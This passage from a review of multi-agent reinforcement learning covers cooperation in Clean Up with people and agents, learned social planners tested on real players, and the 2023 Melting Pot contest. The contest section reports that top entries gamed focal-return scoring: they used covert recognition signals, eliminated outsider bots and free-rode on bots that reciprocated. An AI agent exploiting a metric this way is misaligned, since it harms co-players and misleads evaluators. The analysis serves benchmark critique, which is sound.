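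To fill the gap, Hughes and colleagues offered in 2025 an experiment they had first posted in March 2021, under the title *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) is a revised version. It cites papers from 2022, so its text is later than its date suggests. The 2025 paper uses the same 120 participants, test statistics and figures. The evidence from people therefore dates from the early 2020s at the latest, and the 2025 paper mainly adds a new interpretation.

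### Groups of five at the river

The participants came from a volunteer pool at University College London and had an average age of 21.5. After six tutorials, they played in 24 groups of five for 14 episodes of about two minutes each. They earned a basic £15 plus half a penny for each point, up to a limit.

In the seven identifiable episodes, each player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the seven anonymous episodes, a player's four companions looked alike, and the player saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one.

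Clean Up was a dilemma for people too. The team counted players as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode. When all five cooperated, they collected an average of 372 apples each, against 110 when nobody did. A free-rider among four cooperators collected 466, so players had a reason to defect out of greed. They had no reason to defect out of fear, because a lone cooperator collected 150, more than the 110 each player collected when everyone defected. For these participants, the game therefore resembled Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma.

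The table gives average results for people and for the agents the team trained as a model of them. Territoriality measures how much players kept to separate parts of the river, from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return, in points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
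| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Human groups earned 245 points more when players were identifiable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 144 to 339. The difference is clear, but Hughes and colleagues overstate it when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. Anonymous groups earned only a fifth less than identifiable ones and cleaned 15 per cent less. Five defectors would have collected about 550 apples between them and five cooperators about 1,860. On that scale, anonymous groups got about a third of the way from general defection to general cooperation, and identifiable groups about half. (The comparison is rough, because group returns also include fines.)

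### A reward for keeping up with the group

The model uses the same kind of reward as the earlier work on inequity aversion, except that agents compare how much they have cleaned and not how many apples they have eaten. Each agent learns from

$$r = r_e - \alpha\,\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\,\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\,0)$$

where $r_e$ is its reward from the game, $c_{\text{self}}$ its own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ the group's average. Recent cleaning is a running total, $c_j^t = 0.97\,c_j^{t-1} + q_j^t$, where $q_j^t$ is 1 if player $j$ cleans on step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A step of cleaning therefore loses half its weight after about 23 steps.

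The team drew $\alpha$ from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and $\beta$ from 0.16 to 0.20. With typical values, an agent one unit below the group average loses 2.7 points on that step, nearly three apples' worth, while an agent one unit above it loses 0.18. Agents therefore have a strong incentive to clean at least as much as the others and a weak incentive to clean no more than them. The added term is never positive, so an agent can earn positive reward only by eating apples. After training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues see the term as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning during training.

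They trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. In the anonymous condition, they corrupted the agents' information about how much others had cleaned. The 2025 paper describes this corruption as heavy noise and the preprint describes it as a limit on how far an agent could see, but the two report identical results. As in the human groups, agents cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable. They also took turns more often and kept less to separate territories.

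The absolute scores of humans and agents are not comparable because the two versions of the game differed. Human episodes lasted twice as many steps, and apples in the human version grew at full speed until pollution covered 30 per cent of the river. In the agents' version, any pollution slowed growth.

### Matching patterns and shared mechanisms

The match between people and agents on anonymity gives little support to the idea that people cooperated for the same reason as the agents, to protect their reputations. The designers largely built that match in. The agents' added reward depends on information about cleaning, and the anonymous condition degrades that information, so it would have been surprising if the agents had cleaned just as much.

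Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models, such as those based on guilt or niceness, would not predict an effect of anonymity because they do not depend on who did what. But the new formula does not depend on who did what either, since it uses only an agent's own cleaning and the group average. It could equally well describe a wish to do one's fair share. The team also did not run the earlier models under anonymity to check.

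Turn-taking is a better test, since the reward has no term for it. The team scored each entry to the river by how many turns other players had taken since that player's last one. A perfect rota scores 1, and a single player doing all the cleaning scores 0. Five players who entered equally often but in random order would score about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above this level. People scored 0.62, so they shared the cleaning over time but were far from keeping a strict rota. Random order would score lower if some players rarely cleaned, so the human groups may have been somewhat more orderly than this comparison suggests. Turn-taking statistically accounted for 47 per cent of the agents' gain in returns from being identifiable, but only 29 per cent of the human groups' gain.

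Even a close match on turn-taking might not be evidence for reputation. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn than territories in this game. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer, which signals that someone else should go. If so, any motive that gets agents to clean could lead to turn-taking. But McKee and colleagues point out that earlier agents with different motives had found a variety of solutions, some based on territory, so the motive may matter.

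People could also have had other reasons to clean more when they were identifiable. They could see from the bars whether the group needed more cleaning, regardless of any concern for their reputations. Players could also fine one another, losing 4 points themselves and taking 40 from the target, and a free-rider with a distinctive colour and a short bar is easier to fine. The experiment changed the colours and bars together and allowed fines throughout, so it cannot separate these explanations.

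The best evidence for a reputation motive comes from a questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. These ratings show that many people cared how they looked to others, but not how much of the extra cleaning this concern caused.

The team became more cautious. The preprint's abstract states that the model "accurately predicts" patterns of group behaviour. In the 2025 paper, Hughes and colleagues write that other models might reproduce the same findings, and that they do not claim reputation necessarily underlies human cooperation in the game. They present the human results as regularities that any future model of Clean Up should explain. The data support this use better, and the older reward terms have not yet been tested against these regularities. A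 further experiment could show the bars without the colours, or the colours without the bars, and remove the fines. Researchers who compare language models with people have the same difficulty inferring a shared cause from similar behaviour.

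## 2022 to 2025: learned planners that set the rules for people

In the studies described so far, learned agents played alongside people or served as models of them. Between 2022 and 2025, DeepMind researchers also trained social planners, which divided money or suggested connections between players in games with groups of people.

An earlier planner, the AI Economist, set taxes only for simulated agents, which were reinforcement learners that gathered wood and stone and built houses in a two-dimensional world. It arrived at marginal tax rates above 50 per cent for every income level and up to 80 per cent for lower incomes. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, uses the case to illustrate the implausible results that can follow when simulated agents do not behave like people. DeepMind trained its planners on simulated players fitted to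 records of human play.

### Imitate, then optimize

The method has four steps:

1. People play a game under a range of rules, and the researchers record their choices.
2. The researchers fit simulated players to these records. Usually each simulated player is a neural network trained to copy people's choices, as in the Overcooked studies.
3. A planner trains by reinforcement learning on groups of simulated players. Its reward is whatever goal the researchers have chosen, such as votes or total earnings.
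4. The researchers freeze the planner and test it on new people, who play for real money. They can then add the new records to the old ones and repeat the cycle.

Learned planners need simulated players because reinforcement learning takes so many games. The first of the three planners below learned from about 10 million simulated games, far more than any team could run with people.

### A rule chosen by vote

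Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a public-goods game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players receive an equal amount each, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then divides the fund. The team wrote three rules to compete with the planner's:

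- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. Each coin returns only 0.4 coins to the player who gave it, so this is the usual public-goods dilemma.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times each player's own contribution, which removes the dilemma.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players gave.

Suppose the head player gives all 10 coins and each tail player gives 2 out of 4. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

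| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10.24 | 5.12 |

Human players' contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not, and contributed less when the others were poorer.

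The planner's goal was to win votes. Players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. Each vote added a quarter to the chance that the group would get that rule, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically. The simulated players voted for rule A over rule B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(y_A-y_B)}}$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the player's endowment. During training, the planner competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many mixtures of the three.

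The table shows how new groups of people voted. Its last two rows are further tests of the planner.

| Rival to the planner's rule | Votes cast | Share for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The winning rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. Its lead over the hand-written liberal egalitarian rule shrank as players' endowments became less equal. It won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone started with 10 coins, 54.5 per cent when tail players started with 6 or 8, and 47.4 per cent under the most unequal endowments, where the difference was not reliable. With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian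 rules are identical and there is no inequality to correct, so the planner's large lead there came from rewarding contributions more sharply.

The "rational" players in the fourth row were simulated players trained to maximise their own earnings, without human data. The planner trained on them favoured the three tail players, who held most of the votes. With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. When endowments were equal, the two planners did about equally well.

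For the last test, 61 former players trained for about an hour as referees and earned £2 for each vote they won. The payouts they set depended less on players' contributions than the planner's did, and they gave too little to tail players who had been generous. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair division. But the referees had very little practice at this task compared with the planner's millions of games.

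### A planner that recommends links

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that influences who plays with whom and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Sixteen people occupy points on a network. In each of 15 rounds, everyone makes a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. The planner then recommends making or breaking particular links, and the players concerned can accept or refuse.

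The simulated players were formulas, not neural networks. Each player's probability of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, how many of them cooperated and its fixed disposition. The team fitted these formulas to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups.

| Planner | People (groups) | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None: links never change | 176 (11) | 42.8% |
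| Random recommendations | 208 (13) | 57.0% |
| Hand-written rule that clusters cooperators | 176 (11) | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 208 (13) | 77.7% |

Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent. Cooperation therefore rose under the learned planner and fell under every alternative.

Earlier methods had separated defectors from cooperators, on the theory that exclusion protects cooperators and makes defection less profitable. The learned planner was more conciliatory. It nearly always recommended links between two cooperators and recommended breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game, it also recommended many links between defectors and cooperators, but it increasingly recommended breaking these as the game went on. Cooperators came to form a well-connected core, with defectors at the edge who had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

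Defection remained profitable under this treatment. A defector with three cooperating neighbours receives 0.30 a round and would have to pay 0.15 to cooperate. Under the learned planner, defectors always earned at least as much as cooperators on average, yet many of them began to cooperate. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform help explain this, but they did not test either explanation.

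The team tested whether the conciliatory pattern was enough to produce the result. They wrote a simple planner whose recommendations depended only on the two players' last choices and the round number. For a link between a cooperator and a defector, it recommended breaking the link with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. Fourteen new groups cooperated about as much under this planner as under the neural network. The neural network had also produced unusually dense connections between players, so the team tried two planners that built dense connections regardless of how people had behaved. Cooperation fell under both. These controls are good evidence that the conciliatory treatment of defectors mattered, at least in this game.

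### Dividing a shared pool

In the first two games, a bad round did not reduce what was available in the next. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave the planner a pool that could run out. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner allocates units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, and the game ends if the pool empties. If the planner hands out the whole pool and the players return about 71 per cent of it, the pool grows back to its original size. The players can therefore keep about 29 per cent each round without shrinking the pool, but any one player earns more by keeping a larger share.

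In this game, the planner decides what each player receives from the resource, whereas players in Commons Harvest take it themselves. This makes the game a repeated test of trust.

The hand-written rules gave player $i$ an allocation of

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. At $w=1$ everyone receives the same, and at $w=0$ allocations are proportional to what players returned. Each rule failed in its own way when 40 groups of people played under it for 40 rounds. Equal allocation encouraged free-riding, and only 5 per cent of games reached the end. Under proportional allocation 60 per cent did, but never with all four players still receiving anything. A player who once returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and stays out for good. An even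 mixture of the two kept all four players active to the end in 30 per cent of games.

The planner's reward was the total that players kept over the whole game. With new people, this total was about 150 per cent higher under the planner than under the proportional rule. The planner also divided the earnings more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, against just under 0.4 for the proportional rule. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. About 65 per cent of the planner's games lasted to the end, and all four players were still active in 55 per cent of those, or about 36 per cent of all its games. This was only a little better than the mixed rule, so the planner did not reliably keep everyone active.

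When the pool was nearly full, the planner shared almost equally, but when the pool was low, it favoured players who were likely to replenish it. It punished defectors by giving them nothing, typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer. This allowed them to start contributing again, which the proportional rule made impossible.

### A rule that people could understand

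Koster and colleagues reduced this policy to one formula. They kept the equation for the hand-written rules but let the weight on equal sharing depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

They chose the exponent by trying many values on simulated players, and it makes equal sharing decrease quickly as the pool shrinks. The last column below shows what a player who returned nothing in the previous round would receive.

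| Pool | Part shared equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 units |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 units |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 units |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 units |

Players could return only whole units, so a player offered 0.07 could not start contributing again. In effect, the formula keeps defectors out until the pool has recovered and then gives them enough to take part.

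In a second experiment, people earned about as much under the formula as under the neural network, but the formula spread earnings more equally. The team then retrained the network on 990 games, including some played under the formula and some under the original network. The new version produced higher total earnings than the formula, but again spread them less equally. Players still preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

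The comparison of popularity was uneven, however, because players under the formula read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the network were told only its goal. Some of the preference may have come from having the rule explained. The earnings are firmer evidence, and the result held when groups played three games in a row. Earnings grew from the first game to the third under the retrained network and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had been told exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool.

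### How far the simulated players can be trusted

The three planners changed what people did with real money, which the grid-world experiments had not attempted. But people in the planners' games chose only a number or one of two actions each round, and a network can learn to predict such choices from a short list of contributions and payouts. To imitate people in Clean Up, it would have to predict hundreds of small movements from images and infer whether a player meant to clean or was only passing the river. Koster and colleagues expect their method could handle video games but have not tried it on one.

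The planners also depended on how well the simulated players matched people. In Overcooked, varied artificial partners had been enough to train an agent that worked well with people, but in the voting game, a planner trained with rational players instead of imitation players lost the election. Human records may not always be necessary, since Tacchetti and colleagues mention another planner for the same kind of game that was trained with simulated learners and still encouraged real people to contribute.

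Imitation involves what the review calls a paradox. A good planner needs an accurate model of how people behave under good rules, but until such rules exist, the only records available show how people behave under worse ones. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) observed this problem in the investment game. They began with an untrained planner and repeated the cycle of recording, imitating and optimizing seven times. Simulated players from earlier cycles became progressively less accurate at predicting later behaviour, because people changed what they did as the rule changed. Repeating the cycle helped, and it produced a final rule similar to the earlier Democratic AI one with about a quarter as many games. The final rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, though this result (p < 0.06) falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

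Repeating the cycle means trying unfinished rules on people, which is acceptable in a game for small sums but not for taxes or welfare payments. Tacchetti and colleagues add two problems that mostly don't show up in small games. First, a population can move abruptly from one stable pattern to another, as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one. A model trained on behaviour before the change will not predict it. Second, people who know a planner is learning from them may act strategically to influence the rule it chooses.

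### Who chooses the goal

The designers chose each planner's goal: votes in the first experiment, a combination of players' wealth and the quality of recommendations in the second, and total earnings in the third. That choice affects the outcome, since in the pool game the network that earned people the most was not the one they liked best.

Even when people vote, someone has to decide who votes and how to count the votes. The voters in the 2022 experiment came from online recruitment sites in Britain and the United States. A simple majority rule can also sacrifice a minority's interests. Koster and colleagues consider this less worrying in their game, where the majority was also the poorer group, but they accept that it could matter elsewhere and suggest adding protections like those the law gives minorities. They present the method as a way to develop proposals for people to decide on,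 and they reject the idea of "AI government".

Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom built the planners, likewise describe the research as a proof of concept. They argue that public rules need to be understandable to be legitimate, and that a vote leaves out the deliberation and institutions that democracy also depends on. The simple versions partly address the concern about transparency, because in both the network game and the pool game, deep learning found a strategy that people could then write down, inspect and use without the neural network.

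### Language models as simulated players

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to divide many small pools that overlap across a network. The planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, and they too reduced its policy to simpler rules. But their players followed a standard formula from evolutionary game theory, and no people took part.

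Others have used language models as the simulated players, hoping to predict how people would respond to a rule before anyone has played under it. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language model sets income taxes for up to 100 others, each with a written biography and a wage drawn from American census data. Its tax schedule raised the simulated workers' welfare by 93 per cent over the actual US schedule, while a schedule found by a conventional search raised it by 114 per cent. When three workers elected the planner from among themselves, two kept voting each other in and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. These results come from simulation, so they do not show how people would respond to the taxes.

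That step calls for caution. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared groups of open-weight models with published human results. In a public-goods game, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people's contributions by the end. A planner most needs to learn how players' behaviour changes over the rounds, and it would learn this incorrectly from such models. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may do better.

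Adding information about real people helps considerably. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 250 public-goods games whose rules differed from those in its training records. On a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from a second group of people, the language model scored −1.0 without any description of the players. It scored 65.5 when each simulated player was described only by how sharply one earlier participant had cut contributions after others behaved badly. Planners need predictions like these, for rules that the recorded players had not faced. The method still required records from 366 earlier games, and profiles taken from one type of game sometimes worsened predictions about another.

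## 2023: the Melting Pot contest and what its winners did

The team that built Melting Pot produced the results in both of its releases. In the autumn of 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a British charity), MIT and Google DeepMind ran a contest for outsiders at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 of computing time for teams that could not afford their own. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part.

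In their report on the contest, Trivedi and colleagues' working definition of cooperative intelligence is how well an agent reaches its own goals while also promoting social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of co-player. They define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, including the bots'. But they ranked the teams on focal per-capita return alone, which covers only how well agents reach their own goals. To bring in social welfare, they chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals and promote social welfare at the same time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023) told entrants that they would need cooperative behaviour to get a high return. That does not follow from the choice of scenarios, because an agent that can do well by cooperating may be able to do just as well, or better, in some other way.

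### Four games and three phases

Each team submitted one population of agents for each of four games. Three were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest (the sixteen-player berry-planting game) and the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls they claim with a beam. A second beam breaks walls and permanently removes other players. Players can coexist peacefully if they all stay in their own rooms.

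| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

According to AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, 0 was the score of the worst baseline from Melting Pot 2.0 and 1 was the score of the best, though scores could go above 1. A team's final score was its average over the four games. The organizers drew the 12 practice scenarios from the final 51, so teams could use their practice scores to adjust their agents to about a quarter of the final test.

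The ranking was statistically solid. The leading teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organizers dropped the best and worst quarters of episodes, although the gaps shrank considerably.

### The hand-written winner

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for playing each game instead of training a neural network. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) allowed participants to design agents however they liked, and Agapiou and colleagues had said of training that "anything goes" as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios.

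The team put much of its effort into distinguishing teammates from bots. The contest allowed no communication except through visible actions, so the team gave its agents recognition signals.

In Clean Up, the agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in line harvest apples until the episode ends. Any agent that has not reached the wall by then becomes an extra cleaner. A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players have been in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returns when it has seen no apples for three steps. Lining up lets identical agents divide the work after the episode has begun, which gets around Melting Pot's random draw of focal agents.

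In Territory, each agent starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a set sequence. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a bot. Agents that meet later fire the beam once to identify themselves, and since there are only eight other players, anyone who fires it more than eight times is also a bot. The agents navigate by breadth-first search, which finds a shortest route by checking squares in order of their distance from the agent. They treat any square that a bot could hit as an obstacle, and when a bot has just fired, they attack before it can fire again.

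The rules for the other two games are shorter. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent eats the nearest ripe berry, turns other berries red if none are ripe, and zaps green players that come within range. In the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers red tokens, which represent defection, and approaches the nearest available player once it has two tokens of the same colour. It doesn't try to recognise teammates in this game, so it will defect on them too. The winner did worse in this game than other leading teams.

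Another leading team, monkey_king, wrote rules as well. Its agents also lined up in Clean Up, then counted the agents in line to decide how many should clean. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tried to cooperate and switched to defecting only after others had defected repeatedly.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the winner's success to the games being easy for people to understand. The developers could watch their agents play, spot a mistake and correct the rule that caused it. They suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more obscure rules.

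### The learned entries

The best learned entries also depended heavily on their designers. Team Tess-v1 used reward shaping, which gives agents extra rewards for useful intermediate steps. It combined PopArt, the reward-rescaling component that had helped the 2022 baselines, with two established methods: IMPALA, which learns from many games running in parallel, and PPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy. In Clean Up, the training program recorded which agents had cleaned during the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple. Agents therefore learned where cleaning would help instead of firing the cleaning beam as often as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents got 30 points for interacting while holding cooperation tokens.

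Team rookie used value decomposition, a method from fully cooperative games. It trains the agents' networks on the sum of their rewards, so that their separate estimates of future reward add up to an estimate for the whole group. Each agent can then act on its own estimate and still serve the group. Agents trained only this way had never faced a competitor, so the team added selfish players to the training games.

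MeltingTeam stayed closer to the published baselines. In Clean Up, it gave all agents the average reward plus a bonus for cleaning. It kept the bonus below the value of an apple so that agents would not treat cleaning as the goal. For Territory, it trained one agent among idle players, then two together, then three or four.

These teams also wanted to treat insiders and outsiders differently. Rookie hand-wrote a recognition signal for Territory, in which its agents painted only the middle of each wall at the start. It planned another for Allelopathic Harvest using the colour blue, but the team found on the last day that its display software had mixed up red and blue, which ruined its results in that game. MeltingTeam believed the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect on everyone else. It trained pure cooperators only because its agents could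 not tell from the images which group another agent belonged to.

### What happened to the other players

Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. Trivedi and colleagues found this problem especially severe among the hand-written entries. In one recording from Territory, two focal agents find a lone bot nearby, remove it, and then share the territory peacefully. This scores very well in the contest because the bot's losses do not count and the two remaining agents have more walls to claim.

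A recording from Clean Up is harder to judge. The bots in that scenario clean if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents line up, recognise one another, get the bots to begin cleaning and then eat apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, since the river does get cleaned, but the focal agents are still free-riding on bots that were willing to reciprocate.

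The organizers drew three lessons:

- They had assumed that reinforcement learners would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not reckoned with people writing policies by hand.
- Ranking teams game by game would have stopped anyone from winning on the strength of a few games. The top two teams did very well in some and very badly in others. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
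- Several measures of social welfare, and not one focal score, would have discouraged antisocial play.

An invented example illustrates the second problem. A team that scores 2.4, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 in the four games averages 1.3. It ranks above a team that scores 1.2 in every game, even though it fails two games and the other team beats the best baseline in all four.

Trivedi and colleagues still call Melting Pot an unsolved problem and note that scores could be higher in the vast majority of scenarios. However, their findings show that higher scores would not by themselves mean that agents had learned to cooperate.

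### Profiles of ability

An entry's average score over 51 scenarios does not show what it is good at. The contest report therefore tried a statistical method called a measurement layout, which estimates an entry's abilities from its scores. Researchers first label each scenario with the demands it makes. If an entry's score drops whenever a certain demand is present, the model infers that the entry probably lacks the matching ability. The model can then predict the entry's scores in other scenarios from these inferred abilities.

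The first attempt covered eight submissions and eight abilities, one for each game and four general ones, such as coping as a visitor. The winner was strong on most of the general abilities but the weakest of the eight submissions in the prisoner's dilemma. The model's squared error on held-back results averaged 0.026, compared with 0.055 for a forecast that repeated each team's average score. These averages are recalculated from the figures for each team because the printed averages do not match them. A standard machine-learning predictor had a lower error, 0.013, but does not give a profile of abilities.

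Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked specifically at prosocial abilities. They began with 16 yes-or-no demands, dropped duplicates and kept the seven that went with lower scores: dealing with newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. For each entry, the expected score in scenario $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

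where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it does not, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is a "base chance" that stands in for every absent demand. Scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. For the winner's best entry, the model estimated a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42. Its expected score is therefore $0.84^7$, or about 0.30, where none of the seven demands is present, and $0.84^6 \times 0.42$, or about 0.15, where only reciprocity is.

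For most submissions, the layouts predicted new results better than the entry's average score did. They were slightly less accurate than the best black-box predictors. No method predicted much for several submissions, so Tešić and colleagues interpret only the profiles of entries for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Among these, high scores did not consistently go with prosocial ability. Some lower-scoring entries were better than some of the leaders at following conventions, reciprocating and dealing with newcomers, but the leaders had a higher base chance. Tešić and colleagues conclude that top teams, including some with learned policies, plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

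The evidence for that last step is weaker than it looks. Several of the demands are rare, and the base chance takes the place of each one that is absent, so an entry that scores well across scenarios will get a high base chance almost automatically. Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as another explanation. The winner also had an estimated visitor ability of 0.97, so its success did not depend on being surrounded by teammates.

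A deeper problem is that the layouts estimate every ability from focal returns, so an agent that tricks reciprocating bots into cleaning the river, then eats the apples, gets credit for reciprocity. The profiles can show that high scorers did badly where a scenario called for a prosocial skill, but not whether an agent that did well there cooperated or exploited others. The bots' returns and the recordings are more direct evidence of which it did.

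### How far the contest discredits the benchmark

The case against Melting Pot is that its best-known public test was won by a program that did no learning, and so could not have learned about cooperation, and that treated outsiders as obstacles or targets. The organizers had said in advance that high returns would require cooperation. The loophole was not new. Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring the bots' returns in 2021, but the 2023 contest left that measure out of its ranking.

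The same fact also helps the defence, because a better ranking needs no new games or bots. In the contest's NeurIPS programme, Trivedi and colleagues had listed among its aims finding out what kinds of solution current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead to, and the results gave a clear answer. The fault might have stayed hidden for longer if all the entries had been learned.

The scoring rule can be corrected, but adding the bots' rewards to the score would not be enough. That change would reward agents for feeding free-riders and might penalize them for punishing defectors, which the organizers had wanted them to do. Correcting the score would also leave the recognition signals in place. Mixing agents from different teams in one episode would make a private signal much less useful, and keeping some of the games secret would make it hard to win with rules written for four known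 maps. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the report on the successor contest for language-model agents, describes a test of whether agents find opportunities for mutual gain.

On balance, the contest discredited focal return as a measure of cooperative intelligence, so the fact that eight teams beat the baseline doesn't show eight advances in cooperation. The contest did much less damage to the idea of testing agents with unfamiliar co-players, because those tests revealed how the winners treated outsiders. Self-play would have shown only the two agents sharing their territory peacefully, since there would have been no outsiders for them to remove.

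## 2023 to 2026: the cost of training and faster versions of the games

Training agents for Melting Pot took so much computing that the contest's organizers helped some teams pay for it. For the 2022 release, Agapiou and colleagues trained every agent and every exploiter for a billion steps. Even this DeepMind team described its computing budget as limited and tuned its learning settings on only some of the games.

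### Why a billion steps took so long

Melting Pot shows each player an 11 by 11 area of the grid as an image of 88 by 88 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a network receives 23,232 numbers per step to describe 121 cells. Clean Up has seven players, so the program draws seven such images at every step, and the agents' networks must locate the apples and dirt in them.

The games ran on CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors, while the networks were trained on accelerators. These are graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPU chips, which do thousands of similar calculations in parallel. In the 2022 set-up, the networks also ran on accelerators when choosing actions, so images had to be sent to the accelerators and actions sent back throughout every game. An accelerator sits idle much of the time unless many CPUs supply it with data.

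Guo and colleagues wrote that Melting Pot requires more than 1,000 CPUs. They measured a single copy of Clean Up running at about 2,700 steps per second with players moving at random. At that speed, one copy needs more than four days to play a billion steps, not counting any time spent on learning.

Some outside groups trained for far fewer steps. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that each training run took about 16 hours on an Nvidia A100, a high-end GPU, and plots results over 1.5 million steps, or 0.15 per cent of a billion. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests agents that learn to predict how the game will unfold, used 500,000 steps and left out the test scenarios. It studied cooperation between familiar partners, so cost may not have been why it left them out. The standard algorithm it used for comparison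 struggled to learn even useful visual features from so little data.

### Putting the game and the learner on one chip

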